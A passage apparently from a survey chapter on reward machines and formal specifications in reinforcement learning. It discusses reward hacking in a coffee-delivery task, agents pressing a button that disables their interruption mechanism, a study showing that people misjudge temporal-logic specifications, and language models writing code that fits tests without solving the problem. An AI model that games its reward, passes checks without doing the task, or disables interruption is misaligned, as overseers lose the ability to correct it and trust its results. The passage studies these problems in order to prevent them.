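In the coffee task, the event $c$ means only that the robot is at the coffee machine, not that it still has coffee when it reaches the office. Suppose a full cup forces the robot to take two steps per cell. Delivering the coffee then takes 10 steps and earns $0.9^9 = 0.39$. If the robot can empty the cup as it leaves the machine, it needs only 6 steps and earns 0.59. Both behaviours satisfy the formula, so training favours emptying the cup.

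Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means that the agent earns its reward in a way the designer didn't intend. A related problem is a harmful *side effect*, such as leaving the coffee machine's tap running. A simple reward machine gives the same rewards to any two runs with the same trace, so no formula over $c$, $o$ and $d$ can discourage the robot from leaving the tap on. The designer first has to think of the tap and add an event for it.

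Toro Icarte and colleagues concede that reward machines don't generally solve either problem, although they may make it easier to describe tasks that unfold over time. They also mention a proposal by Hadfield-Menell and others to treat a hand-written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted.

A formula can prevent a problem the designer anticipated. One environment in Bacchiani's audit contains a button that disables the mechanism for interrupting the agent. When the reward covered only the task, 47 of 50 agents pressed the button. None of the 100 agents trained on a formula that forbade this pressed it. They completed the task in only half of their runs, the maximum possible with interruptions enabled. Pressing the button raised the first group's reward and nothing in that reward discouraged it, so those agents weren't malfunctioning.

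A reward can look like a loophole without changing the best policy, as with the shaping rewards for breaking a vase described earlier. A designer therefore has to check what the trained agent does as well as the individual rewards.

Scoring each part of a run separately helps show where the agent failed. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner use their behaviour trees to divide a run into subtasks and measure how close each came to succeeding. In the earlier robustness example, the overall score of −0.3 doesn't show whether the robot missed the coffee machine or the office, but the separate scores do. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner can also use these scores during training to give the agent more practice on its weakest subtask. The robot with the empty cup would still get full marks on both parts, because the scores measure only whether the agent satisfied the specification, not whether the specification was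 right.

### Is a readable specification easier to check?

One argument for formal specifications is that people can read them and spot mistakes before training begins. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

They then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, each with a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's movements. Participants judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer "yes", "no, because some plans would lose", or "no, because no plan could satisfy it".

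Participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. They did no better with the specification in English or as a decision tree than with the raw formula. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher.

The pattern of mistakes is more worrying than the average. Participants usually recognized a valid specification, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Reviewers with this bias would tend to approve the faulty specifications they were meant to catch.

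The experiment is limited evidence about reward machines. Most participants were new to the logic and had only a short introduction, and they had no software to help them. Siu and colleagues also didn't test whether people do better with an ordinary reward program. The results show that being able to read a formula doesn't make its consequences obvious, but they don't show that formulas are harder to check than code.

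Everyday names for events may add to the problem. Siu and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Vinter and others on computer scientists trained in the specification language Z. When a specification mentioned real-world things, they tended to reason informally from what they knew about them. Someone who reads "coffee, then office" may likewise picture a full cup, although the formula doesn't require one.

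A firmer advantage of formulas is that programs can analyse them. For the mistranslation $\mathbf{F}c \wedge \mathbf{F}o$, a program that lists the shortest accepted traces with one event per step would return two: $\{c\}, \{o\}$ and $\{o\}, \{c\}$. The second shows that the formula allows the robot to visit the office before it has coffee. Since reviewers tend to approve too easily, they should spend most of their effort on traces that ought to fail. Checking traces can't reveal an empty cup, because the cup doesn't appear in any trace, so somebody also has to watch the robot.

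### Does a visible reward invite gaming?

Hiding the scoring rule from an agent doesn't prevent gaming, though an agent that can see the rule might seem more likely to look for loopholes. The simulated cyclist that rode in circles received only numerical rewards, and it found the loophole by trial and error because circling brought it more reward.

It also matters which part of the system uses the rule. With counterfactual experiences (CRM), only the training algorithm uses the reward machine. The resulting policy maps a cell and a machine state to an action, without accounting for what the designer meant or how the scoring might fail.

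For this kind of agent, seeing the reward function's structure doesn't change which policy is best. If emptying the cup is optimal, tabular Q-learning eventually learns to empty it with or without CRM, though probably in fewer steps with CRM. A slower learner might not find the loophole before training ends, but it would also take longer to learn the behaviour the designer wants.

A language model that reads its scoring rule can look for loopholes by reasoning instead of trial and error. From the rule "be at the office after visiting the coffee machine", it could infer that arriving with an empty cup is enough. Language models trained against automatic checks sometimes learn to pass the checks without doing the task, for example by writing code that fits the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Hiding the check gives only partial protection, because a capable model may guess what it is likely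 to measure. But a model that understands the rule could also point out the gap to the rule's designer.

Reward-machine experiments can't show how much visibility matters for such models, because their agents are mostly tables and small neural networks. Even LTL2Action, whose network receives the formula as an input, learns only which actions tend to satisfy it. The medical rubric experiment doesn't answer the question either, because Zhou and colleagues attribute the harm from a permanently visible rubric to dependence on it, not to gaming. A direct test would train copies of the same language model on the same flawed reward, show the rule to only one group, and count how often each group exploits the flaw.

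Until such evidence exists, a designer has little reason to hide a reward machine from an algorithm like CRM. If the agent can reason about the rule, the designer should also keep some checks that aren't used in training. In the coffee task, a scale at the office could weigh the cup. If the machine records a delivery but the scale shows that the cup is empty, the specification has a loophole.
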